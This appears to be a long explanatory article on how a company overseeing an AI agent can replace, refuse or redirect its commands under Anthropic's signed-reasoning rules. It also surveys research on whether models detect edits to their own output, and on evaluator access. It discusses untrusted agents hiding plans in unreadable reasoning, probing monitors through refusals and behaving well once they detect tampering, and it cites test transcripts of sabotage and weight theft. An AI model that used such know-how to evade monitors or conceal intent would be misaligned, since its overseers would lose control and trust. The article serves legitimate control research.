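Anthropic checks for edited histories with a feature called "preserved thinking", which it introduced to make it harder to train other models on Claude's reasoning. Each reasoning block has a signature that ties it to the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block. When the caller sends the block back, the server compares these with the new request. Anthropic says each block also records the reasoning block before it, so a caller can't remove one from the middle of the history without invalidating the later ones.

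The reasoning block at step 17 is therefore tied to steps 1 to 16, but not to the installation command, which comes after it. The block at step 18 is tied to the command and its result, in whatever form the company sent them.

The table lists the changes that Anthropic says a caller can and can't make between two requests.

| Change | Reasoning blocks after the change |
|---|---|
| Add messages at the end | Valid |
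| Change the output limit, tool choice or another setting outside the system prompt, tools and messages | Valid |
| Add or move cache markers | Valid |
| Add a tool that the model can't see yet and no message has mentioned | Valid |
| Remove every reasoning block before some point | Valid |
| Have Anthropic's server summarize or clear old content | Valid |
| Leave an expired one-turn system message in place | Valid |
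| Use a new link to an image or document with identical contents | Valid |
| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | Invalid |
| Add text to an earlier user turn, or remove it | Invalid |
| Change the system prompt | Invalid |
| Add an ordinary tool, or remove, rename or edit a tool | Invalid |
| Delete or reword an expired one-turn system message | Invalid |
| Remove a reasoning block from the middle and keep later ones | Invalid |
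| Use a link whose contents have changed | Invalid |

Under these rules, the company has one chance to decide what a tool result contains. For example, the program can remove a password from a test log before sending the log to the agent. Once the agent has produced a new reasoning block, removing the password counts as editing an earlier message.

The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but accounts opened before August 31, 2026 are exempt on Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models. According to Anthropic's support article, Amazon Bedrock accounts, Google Cloud projects and Microsoft Foundry projects also count as accounts, so a long-standing customer may face the check if it opens a new Google Cloud project for its agents.

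An older account that runs its agent on Opus 5.5 can still edit step 17 and keep the later reasoning. Since September, such an account has been able to get a list of the blocks that failed the check but still reached the model, as Anthropic's release notes explain. Before moving to Fable 5.2, a company can use this list to find out how often its software edits the history.

### Replacing the command before the agent continues

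Suppose the company's program receives the installation command, changes the address to the company's own package server, and runs the edited command. The program's next request has to include the agent's message from step 17. To complete the substitution, the program would put the edited command in that message, next to the original reasoning block.

The reasoning blocks in the latest assistant message must match what the model generated. If the caller edits them, rearranges them or drops only some of them, the server returns a "cannot be modified" error. This rule is separate from the check on earlier history, so it applies to old accounts too.

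Neither rule mentions changing a tool call while leaving the reasoning intact. Anthropic's main guide to reasoning prohibits changes to the reasoning blocks. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* tells developers to return the whole message unchanged and warns that rebuilding it triggers an error. Anthropic's sample code also returns the message unchanged. But the documented error concerns the reasoning, and none of these guides says whether the server also checks if the tool call has changed.

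The company can test this on each model it uses by taking a real response, changing one argument of the tool call but not the reasoning, and sending the message back with a tool result. An error would show that the substitution doesn't work in that form. The absence of an error wouldn't prove that it works, because the server sometimes strips reasoning or turns it off for a request without returning an error. The company should therefore also ask for the list of dropped blocks and check whether the reply contains new reasoning. It should run the test several times, since the model may skip reasoning on an easy step.

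If the server accepts the new command, the company has to keep sending that version for the rest of the job. The reasoning block at step 18 will be tied to it, so restoring the original command later would count as an edit. The company should store the original in its own log, not in the history it sends.

An accepted substitution may still leave a contradictory history. The sealed reasoning at step 17 leads up to the original command, and the company can't rewrite it to fit the new one. On several recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, the agent may also write a progress update just before a tool call, saying what it found and what it will do next. This update comes back as a separate reasoning block, of which the company sees at most a summary, but the model gets the full text on the next request. The agent could then read that it was about to install from one address, and might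 notice that the command after it uses another.

The company could avoid the contradiction by removing all the reasoning, but it would lose 17 steps of reasoning to change one command. Anthropic generally requires callers to return reasoning blocks during a chain of tool calls. However, its instructions for recovering from a failed check allow the caller to strip every reasoning block from the history and keep the text and tool calls. The remaining history has no signatures to check.

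Choosing another sample is usually a better way to replace a command. The company can discard the agent's reply at step 17, send the first 16 steps again, and use a new reply that its monitor accepts. The new reply includes the reasoning block that belongs with its command, and the company sends both back unmodified, so the history contains no edits. The agent also doesn't learn that the company rejected a reply, because the rejected reply isn't in its context.

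At the earlier prices for Fable 5.2, each new reply costs about 8 cents with caching. If nine in ten replies install the package from the company's server, the first replacement will probably be acceptable. If every reply uses the unknown address, none is acceptable, and the program should stop the job or ask a person. The overseer also can't use this method to get a specific command. Because the company keeps sampling until the monitor accepts a reply, a monitor that misses one in 20 harmful commands has more chances to miss one.

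### Changing a step that later steps depend on

Suppose the reviewer doesn't find the command until after step 25. If the company then changes the command in the history, the reasoning from steps 18 to 25 fails the check (eight blocks, if the agent reasoned once at each step), while the reasoning from steps 1 to 17 stays valid.

By default, the server rejects the request. The error identifies the first block that failed and usually what changed, such as the system prompt. Sending the same request again produces the same error. If the caller chooses the "drop_block" setting, the server instead removes the failing block and every reasoning block after it. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the removed blocks.

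Rejecting requests with an edited history is the safer default for an overseer. If the company's software edits the history by accident, for example by inserting the current time into the system prompt, the error exposes the mistake before the agent continues without its reasoning. The company can switch to dropping reasoning blocks only for jobs in which it has deliberately changed something, and log each change.

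The setting applies to one request at a time, so the company has to repeat it while the history contains invalid blocks. It could instead delete the listed blocks from its own copy of the history. That seems preferable, because a setting that removes every reasoning block after the first failure might also remove new ones the agent produces after the edit. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the setting works only with reasoning switched on, so the company has to delete the invalid blocks itself when reasoning is off.

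Dropping reasoning costs relatively little in this example, where the job itself costs about $4. The server doesn't charge for the dropped blocks, but the edit breaks the prompt cache from step 17 on. If the context grows by 2,500 tokens a step, as assumed earlier, the server has to process up to 22,500 tokens again, which costs about 23 cents on Fable 5.2. If the agent used 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each of the eight steps and has to redo all of it, that adds 32 cents. Longer reasoning or repeated edits could cost much more, and Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens. It recommends the setting only as a stopgap.

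The effect on the agent's work is harder to estimate. The agent still sees its messages, tool calls and results, but no longer sees the reasoning behind its actions. Suppose that at step 20 it kept an old version of a library because it had reasoned that the new one would break a feature the tests don't cover. Without that reasoning, the old version looks like an oversight, and the agent may upgrade it. An honest agent can therefore make new mistakes after an edit. An overseer studying the agent's behaviour should also treat the later steps as coming from an agent that is missing part of its memory.

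If the model is untrusted, losing the reasoning may help. The overseer can't read the full text of these blocks, so they could carry a plan from one step to the next that never appears in the agent's visible messages. Removing them prevents this, but the model could still form the same plan again. Removal also makes the agent worse at honest work, so a company would need evidence that it helps before doing it routinely.

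Going back is often simpler than editing. The company can cut the history off after step 16 and let the agent continue from there with its earlier reasoning intact. The company loses the work from steps 17 to 25 and has to restore the files to their state after step 16. In an automated software job, repeating nine steps will often take less work than finding out what the agent forgot.

An overseer may also want to remove something the agent read, such as the old setup guide that recommends the unknown address. If the agent read the guide at step 5, deleting it from the history invalidates the reasoning from step 6 on. The server's own tools for trimming a conversation avoid this because the check compares the history as the caller sent it, but they are imprecise. According to Anthropic's *context editing* documentation from 2025, the server clears the oldest tool results first and by default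 leaves the tool calls visible. The company can exempt particular tools from clearing, but a rule based on age and tool name may also remove results that the agent needs.

Compaction gives the company somewhat more choice. Since September, callers have been able to request a summary whenever they choose, send it in place of the older turns, and keep recent turns word for word. The reasoning in those recent turns can stay valid. But the server signs the summary, so the company can't edit it. The summary might repeat the guide's advice, and the recent reasoning may still rely on the guide. To make sure the agent no longer sees the advice, the company has to write its own summary and start a new conversation without any of the old reasoning.

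### Leaving the history alone and changing what happens

The company can avoid all of these rules by leaving the agent's command in the history and having its own program run a different one. For example, the program could install every package from the company's server, whatever address the agent wrote, and report in the tool result that the package came from that server. The unknown package never reaches the company's files, and the history contains exactly what the agent wrote and what the program reported. This works best for predictable changes, such as redirecting a download or limiting which folders a command can touch, and less well if the safe action would produce a very different result from the one the agent expects.

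The program can also refuse the call. It returns a message that the company doesn't allow installations from that address as the call's result, and the agent continues at step 18. If the agent made three calls at once, the program can refuse one and run the other two, since each call gets its own result. A specific refusal helps an honest agent, which can then look for the package elsewhere.

The program could reveal less by reporting that the address didn't respond, which the agent might take for a network fault. But an honest agent may then waste several steps trying to fix the network, and a hostile one may try again. The company's reviewers would also have to remember that some errors in the history weren't real. A plain refusal is probably the better default, with vaguer messages reserved for cases where the company has a reason to hide its rule.

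The company can give the agent a new instruction by adding a system message partway through the conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that such a message takes precedence over the original system prompt and the user's instructions. The company has to place it after the tool result, because a system message between a tool call and its result causes an error. At step 17, the order is therefore the command, the refusal, and then the new instruction.

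Anthropic advises phrasing these messages as facts, because Claude resists instructions that seem to work against the user. For example, "The company's server is the only permitted package source" is better than an order to ignore the user's request. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 follow these messages less reliably, because their training against malicious instructions in tool results can lead them to ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result. Anthropic still recommends using system messages for notices from the company's software on these models, so the company should test whether its agent follows them.

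The company can make the message expire after one step, so that the agent sees it at step 18 but not at step 19. The company still has to leave the expired message in the history it sends. Expiry saves tokens but doesn't make the agent forget the message, because any reasoning the agent wrote while the message was visible remains.

A system message can also withdraw a tool. After step 17, the company might withdraw the general shell tool and offer a narrower installation tool that accepts only approved sources. It declares both tools at the start and hides the narrower one until it's needed. With a beta feature that Anthropic launched in September, the message can define a new tool or redefine an existing one from that point on. The original tool list doesn't change, so the earlier reasoning stays valid and the cache still works.

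Withdrawing a tool is stronger than giving an instruction, because the company's program can refuse any further calls to that tool. But the agent may still reach the same result through another tool. Without the shell, it could add the package to the project's dependency list, and the next test run might install the package. So the overseer has to keep checking the agent's use of the remaining tools for the effect it wanted to prevent.

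All of these methods give the agent some information. After a refusal, a hostile agent knows that the company noticed the address, and it can choose a less conspicuous action next time. It learns more about what the monitor flags from each further refusal, so the program should count refusals across the job and stop the agent after a few. A silent redirection reveals less, but the agent may still discover it from the tool's output or the installed files.

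The original command and the reasoning behind it also stay in the agent's context for the rest of the job. An overseer can't make the agent continue as if it had chosen the safe command from the start just by adding messages. For that, the company needs another sample from step 17, or an API that accepts a changed command.

### How other providers treat an edited history

OpenAI's rules are similar to Anthropic's, but after an edit OpenAI drops the later reasoning, whereas Anthropic rejects the request by default. A program written for Claude that relies on this error to detect accidental edits may therefore miss them after a move to GPT-6.2.

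With OpenAI's API, the company could delete the setup guide from step 5 and keep the reasoning from the following steps, because the API lets whole items be deleted. It would probably also have to delete the tool call that fetched the guide, because an identifier links the two. On Claude, the same deletion would invalidate every later reasoning block.

OpenAI's stored responses work for refusals and new samples. But to substitute a command, the company using the API has to send the whole history itself, and the rule on edited histories then applies.

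GPT-6 also has two features that help an overseer intervene during a job. OpenAI says that asynchronous tool calls let the agent continue with other parts of the task while the company's program holds one call. The program could hold the installation command for a reviewer and send the refusal or the result later. The whole job doesn't have to stop, but the agent may take several more steps before it learns the outcome, and each of them needs checking too. Mid-turn steering lets the company send new instructions while the model is still working, without losing the work it has completed. An overseer could use this to correct an agent early, though an untrusted model may not follow the correction.

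Google's Gemini models have their own encrypted records of reasoning, called thought signatures. A company that wants to replace a Gemini agent's commands should run the same changed-call test on Gemini, since one provider's rules are a poor guide to another's.

Buying Claude through an intermediary makes it harder to predict whether an edit will be accepted. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, says that some providers of Fable 5.1 already reject edited histories and others could start. OpenRouter passes the error on to the caller, but drops reasoning only if the caller asks. A substitution that works with one provider may therefore fail when OpenRouter sends the next request to another, so a company should use the same provider for the whole job.

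If the company runs an open-weight agent on its own machines, it can edit the agent's reasoning along with the command, because the reasoning is ordinary text and no signature ties it to the rest of the history. The company can replace the command at step 17 and rewrite the sentences that led to it, so that the plan and the action agree. It can also make this change after step 25 and keep the reasoning from every step after 17. Those later steps may still mention the original address, so the company has to search the whole history to make the edit consistent. It should also check which parts of the earlier reasoning its chat template passes to the model, because changing text that the template leaves out has no effect.

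## Do models notice that their own output was changed?

Models sometimes notice that their output was changed, but they rarely mention it unless someone asks. They also often go back to what they would have said, without any sign that they recognised the change. The evidence comes mostly from short conversations, and much of it from older or open-weight models.

Suppose the API accepts the company's substitution at step 17, so the history shows the agent installing the package from the company's server. This keeps the unknown package out whether or not the agent notices. But the overseer may also want to see how the agent behaves for the rest of the job. If the agent notices that the command isn't its own, it has learned that someone is changing its actions, and a hostile agent could behave well until the job ends. If it doesn't notice, it may still return to the unknown address at step 18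 because it prefers that source. Either way, the later steps don't show what the agent would have done after choosing the safe command itself.

### Detection and resistance

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured two reactions to changed text. Detection means that the model, when asked, labels the text as not its own. Resistance means that the model moves back toward its usual answer, even if it never flags a problem.

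The researchers tested models with questions about everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, because a model may reject harmful text for its content alone. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept 1,527 of them. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and used only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. They started with 22 models that accept prefilling (23 according to an appendix), and eight had enough stable preferences to stay in the study.

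They then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer into the model's reasoning, into the first 25 or so words of its answer, or into the conversation as a complete earlier reply. In the last case, the user then asked for a final answer. After the model responded, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with the last column calculated from the others.

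| Place of insertion | Disowned the text | Disowned it but followed it | Resisted without disowning it | Resisted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% | about 48% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | about 19% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% | about 33% |

The last row matters most to the company because replacing a complete earlier reply is the only one of these three edits that customers can still try on models that don't support prefilling. Opus 4.5 disowned few of these replies but went back to its usual answer in about a third of cases. In unedited conversations, it never disowned its own text and changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. An agent may therefore react to a substitution without mentioning it.

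Detecting inserted text and resisting it depend on different factors. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, Claude models became much more likely to disown it but hardly more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's preference. For Opus 4.5, the odds of resistance were about 32 times as high when the text did. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated.

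When the researchers had Opus 4.5 write the insertions in imitation of five of its own answers, detection fell to 6 percent for reasoning and to zero for the other two places. This gives the company another reason to replace a command with a new sample from the same agent instead of one from a different model. The difference in detection may be smaller for an agent, because a shell command leaves less room for style than a paragraph about video games.

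### How the question affects the answer

The detection rates in the table come from a test that deliberately restricted the model by making it answer without thinking. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of the changes to its reasoning.

To account for false alarms, Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of foreign text disowned + share of own text claimed)

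A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it scored 96 percent on changed reasoning, so it mislabeled at most 8 percent of its own text as not its own. On complete earlier replies, it scored 69 to 72 percent when the researchers either let it reason or explained in detail how insertion works. It scored lower in every condition when the question didn't mention insertion.

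The high figures for reasoning, including the 95 percent, are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a change to its real hidden reasoning. Claude's API doesn't let callers write that reasoning, so the researchers put an imitation of it in the visible reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes in that format when it answers a casual question, and its explanations nearly always mentioned the odd structure.

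A system prompt that mentioned possible insertions also raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But the model also began to second-guess itself, changing its answer in 12 percent of untouched conversations in the test with a complete earlier reply. A company that plans to edit an agent's history should therefore avoid telling the agent that edits may occur, including in tool descriptions and error messages.

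### Tests on agent transcripts

The highest detection rate in an agent setting is 88 percent, again for Opus 4.5, but the experiment had no control for false positives. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights out of the company. They cut each transcript off near the end, had the model continue it, and asked the model whether the earlier messages were its own.

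There is no control set of similar transcripts that Opus 4.5 wrote itself, and one would be hard to obtain because the model seldom behaves that badly. Without one, the balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 44 percent, if the model would also disown every transcript it wrote, to 94 percent, if it would disown none.

The researchers were able to include such a control with harmless transcripts, and they generated 17,835 of them. Some came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for agents to fix, and these are the closest match to the maintenance job. The table gives balanced accuracy on these transcripts for four ways of asking the question.

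| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 80.0% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| No mention of insertion | 53.7% | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| Invitation to reason first | 52.2% | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| Detailed explanation of insertion | 76.7% | 86.3% | 58.2% |

In one comparison on these bug fixes, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, so its detection rate alone would have been misleadingly high. The same wording could also help one model and hurt another. Inviting the model to reason raised Opus 4.6's score by 24 points but lowered Opus 4.5's by 28.

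The scores also depended on the type of transcript. On ordinary chats, Opus 4.5 scored between 50 and 55 percent with all four questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 74 percent with the basic question. So a company can't use a model's score on chats to predict how it will react in a software job.

### What else can look like recognition

Some of the apparent recognition came from the test software. Inspect, the UK AISI's open-source testing framework, sometimes added a hidden tag to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. The researchers couldn't see the tags in the normal transcript viewer, but the tested model received them. On chat transcripts, Opus 4.5 appeared to recognise foreign text 34 percent of the time with the tags and 10 percent without them. On the software tasks, the rate rose from 43 to 51 percent without the tags, but with only 47 transcripts this may be chance.

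A company's own program could introduce the same kind of error. If it saves a substituted command in a slightly different format from the agent's other commands, a test may measure only whether the agent notices the format, not whether it recognises its own decisions. To rule this out, the company should compare the raw requests it sends, including any fields that its log viewer hides.

Some models also seem to take credit for good work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models claimed successful bug fixes as their own more often than failed ones. An agent might accept a substituted command as its own if it works and disown it if it causes an error, even if the agent cannot tell who wrote it.

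A model's dislike of the content is harder to separate from its recognition of its own output. A model may say "not me" about a transcript of sabotage because it believes it would never commit sabotage. That inference is reasonable, but it wouldn't help the model notice that a harmful command had been replaced with a harmless one.

However, models don't always disown text they dislike. Wang and colleagues repeated their preference test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. When they changed its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in 86.8 percent of cases, up from 48.7 percent on the everyday questions. But its balanced accuracy at detecting changes fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent. In its continuations, it objected to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written it.

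### What models say when nobody asks

Asking a model directly about tampering may lead it to say yes. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) cites evidence that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected something. This tendency can't explain Opus 4.5's results on everyday preferences, where it had no false positives, but it could inflate detection rates in tests without a control condition.

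Most overseers won't ask their agent whether its history is genuine, so its unprompted reactions matter more than its answers when asked. Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, replacing one assistant message in most versions. When asked how likely it was that someone had replaced the message, Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced messages from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80. When the user only asked the models to continue, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its replies. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also describes the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

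Cetoli's benchmark uses a much cruder change. While a model answers a factual question, the software replaces every "the" in its output with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continues from the altered text. The benchmark tested 19 open-weight models, each on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote, and an answer could receive several labels.

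| Reaction | Share of answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Said that a word had been replaced | 0–1.3% |

When the models did comment on the odd word, they usually attributed it to a typo, a mistake in the user's question, or a joke of their own. In one example, Gemma 3 27B pointed out the word "scarf", answered correctly, and wrote that it had been trying to be playful.

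These results show that a model can react strongly to an edit without identifying its cause. An overseer's edit would probably be less disruptive, because a sensible command on the company's server is much less strange than "scarf" in place of every "the". Cetoli also tested only models small enough to fit on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, some of them compressed, and used no human judges.

### Changes in the probabilities

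A model's next-token probabilities can shift even when its text shows no reaction. In Cetoli's test, the model became less certain after a replacement in all 19 cases. Cetoli measured surprisal, the negative log-probability of each token the model wrote, over the eight tokens after each replacement. Average surprisal rose by 0.06 to 0.54 compared with an unaltered answer, which means the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell by 6 to 42 percent.

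Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a subtler effect with fluent text. They measured entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i)

In the earlier example with "passed", "failed" and "finished", the entropy is 0.80 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, where "passed" is much more likely, it is about 0.35.

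The researchers had five open-weight models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model read all the answers as if it had written them. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This gap was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the version of Llama 3.1 70B that had not been trained as an assistant.

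Text from the same model can also raise entropy if it goes against what the model was about to say. When an assistant model is asked to think of a food and describe it, it has usually chosen one before it writes the first word. The researchers started the model's answer with "Haggis is", taken from its own answer to a question about haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the question had asked for haggis.

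A substitution could therefore make an agent's later actions more varied, even if the agent never comments on it. Suppose the company replaces the command at step 17, resamples step 18, and finds a strange action in 5 percent of draws. The agent might produce that action less often after a command it wrote itself. More draws would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50 percent chance that someone had prefilled its answer, and asked whether this had happened. In the five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored record of the question with the record of a question that matched the inserted topic. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

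The model apparently compared the answer with what it had intended to write, and did so only when giving its verdict. The signals linked to surprise and entropy did not affect that verdict, so a model could become less certain after an edit and still report that nothing is wrong.

### Edited reasoning in open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose reasoning the company can edit, seem poor at noticing these edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. They changed half of the reasoning samples, for example by adding an irrelevant step, deleting the second half of the reasoning, or replacing it with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

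Even when warned that changes were possible, the models were usually only slightly more accurate than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. Without the warning, they did no better than guessing. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests that they were looking for oddities rather than for their own style. Napa and colleagues expect the leading closed models to do better, but couldn't test them because their APIs don't allow prefilled reasoning.

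Edited reasoning also usually changes what an agent does next. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted text favouring an agent's second-choice action into its reasoning. The agent switched to the inserted action every time when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Even a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6 percent of cases.

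### Testing a competent substitution

None of these studies tests the edit that matters most here, which is a competent replacement for one command in a current model's long job. Wang and colleagues asked about whole transcripts in their agent tests and used chats to test single replacements. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models well behind the current ones, and they point out that agent histories mix the model's text with large amounts of text from tools and files.

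The existing detection rates could therefore be too high for the company's agent, because a short installation command gives it little to recognise. They could also be too low. If the agent's sealed reasoning still leads up to the original command, the agent could notice the mismatch without recognising its own style. Newer models may also be better at this. In the test with 198 conversations, Claude 3.5 Haiku was barely better than chance, Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.71, and Opus 4.6 had the highest score.

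If the API accepts changed tool calls, the company can measure the effect for itself with a sham edit. It replaces one of the agent's harmless commands with a different command that does the same thing. It then samples the next step many times from both the original and the edited history, keeping the reasoning blocks the same in both, and counts how often the agent repeats, questions or undoes the command. Because both commands do the same thing, a difference in these counts would come from the edit itself.

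Distinguishing a 5 percent rate from a 15 percent rate takes 70 samples from each history, according to the formula for comparing votes. At the earlier price of about 8 cents per sample on Fable 5.2, the 140 samples would cost roughly $11. The company should run the test on several kinds of step. It should collect all the samples before asking the agent about tampering, because the question could change the behaviour the test measures.

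## Why were these controls withdrawn, and who can still get them?

Anthropic says it stopped callers from editing an agent's history because people were using such edits to copy its models. Most explanations for the withdrawal of log-probabilities, sampling settings and prefilling are guesses by outsiders. The laboratories still have every control on their own models, and in autumn 2026 they began to share some of that access with a few outside evaluators. Their customers still have only the public API.

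### What Anthropic says

Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and Anthropic's terms prohibit distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic says illicit distillation happens on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts, and that altering earlier turns is a common way to extract Claude's encrypted reasoning. A model trained on that reasoning could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there.

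It gives two more reasons for making reasoning blocks unreadable to other accounts. The blocks can contain private information that nobody notices when sharing a transcript, and the restriction stops a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned from using the collected transcripts from a new account.

Anthropic accepts that editing a history has legitimate uses. It lists shortening a long conversation, inserting reminders and changing tools, and offers a replacement for each, but it doesn't list substituting a safer command. Its explanation also doesn't mention prefilling, sampling settings or forced tool choice, so it can't be taken as the reason for those removals.

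### What outsiders infer

There are two common explanations for the loss of log-probabilities. The article that O'Reilly reprinted suggests distillation again, because a model trained to copy another learns more from each example if the example includes probabilities. The other is that probabilities reveal trade secrets. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that detailed probability output can leak facts about a closed model, such as its size. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this leakage among the security risks of giving probabilities to outside evaluators.

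The second explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour very well. OpenAI has dropped and restored log-probabilities more than once, and GPT-6 Luna returns them only with reasoning off, although its size is presumably the same either way. OpenAI may want to protect the hidden reasoning, which affects the probabilities of the answer, or there may be an ordinary engineering reason. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to remove the settings but doesn't explain why.

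The O'Reilly article suggests that prefilling was withdrawn for security reasons. Callers who write the start of a reply can sometimes get a model to ignore its safety training, and the article cites research in which this worked very well on open-weight models. However, the article argues that many companies already screen prompts with classifiers and could screen prefills too.

Fixing the temperature is harder to explain as protection against copying. Someone copying the model can still buy as many samples as they like, and at temperature 1 those samples reflect the model's own probabilities. Perhaps the providers only want to support settings they have tested, but that is a guess.

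### The case for giving them back

The O'Reilly article argues that these features would cost providers almost nothing and that developers need them where mistakes are serious, as in medicine and law. It proposes keeping the ordinary API simple and adding an advanced one that would return the full reasoning and the 20 most likely tokens at every position, and would let developers stop a reply midway and branch from it. But distillers would presumably be among the first to sign up, so the provider would have to vet its users.

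Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, had already recommended something similar for trusted researchers. They reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers, and found that some had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access. This especially affected work on behaviours that appear only in the most capable models. Their proposed "research API" would show output probabilities, let researchers change the sampling method, and keep old model versions available after new releases. Keeping old versions would help any overseer whose protocol depends on a model about to be retired.

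Vetting seems a reasonable way to separate overseers from distillers. A company with a contract and a known address is easy to distinguish from thousands of fake accounts, though it could still misuse the access. Anthropic already verifies the organizations that use Mythos 5.2, but those organizations face the same restrictions as everyone else.

### How the two proposals classify access

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five unranked categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and information about the model, such as its training data. Log-probabilities fall under sampling.

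Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Access Level 1 (AL1) covers what an evaluator can learn from a model's inputs and outputs. AL2 adds partial access to what produces those outputs, and AL3 adds full access to the internals. They match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. In their reading, AL1 is the minimum and AL2 is the current state of the art.

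| Control | Category in Bucknall and Trager | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Sampling | AL1 |
| Full text of the reasoning | No entry | AL1 |
| Log-probabilities | Sampling | AL2 |
| Sampling settings | Sampling | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Fine-tuning | AL2 |
| Full access to activations | Inspecting | AL3 |
| Prefilling | No entry | No entry |
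| Editing an agent's history | No entry | No entry |

The last two rows are a problem for control research because an evaluator could negotiate everything in AL2 and still be unable to replace an agent's command or restart a reply from the middle. Anyone who needs these controls would need to name them in the agreement.

Bucknall and Trager also describe "scoring", in which the caller names the tokens and the API returns their probabilities. This is more useful than getting log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. A monitor could get the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, or of all 101 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, without being limited by the cap of 20.

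Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have log-probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer samples and so partly make up for short deadlines. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" and think contracts and technical safeguards would leave little security risk.

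Its precedents for log-probabilities and sampling settings date from 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI offered both to ordinary customers. Evaluators now have to negotiate for features that anyone could once buy. The levels also don't match today's customer access well. GPT-6 Luna offers two AL2 features when reasoning is off, but its customers lack some AL1 features, such as a version of the model without safety training.

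### What evaluators received in 2026

In early 2026, outside evaluators mostly got temporary access to models and confidential documents. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but METR says they had no editorial control.

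For a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). An evaluator can use this material to check the company's reasoning, but not to run new experiments on the model.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

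In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. It named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is leading the work, as the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it relies on the companies for access and free tokens.

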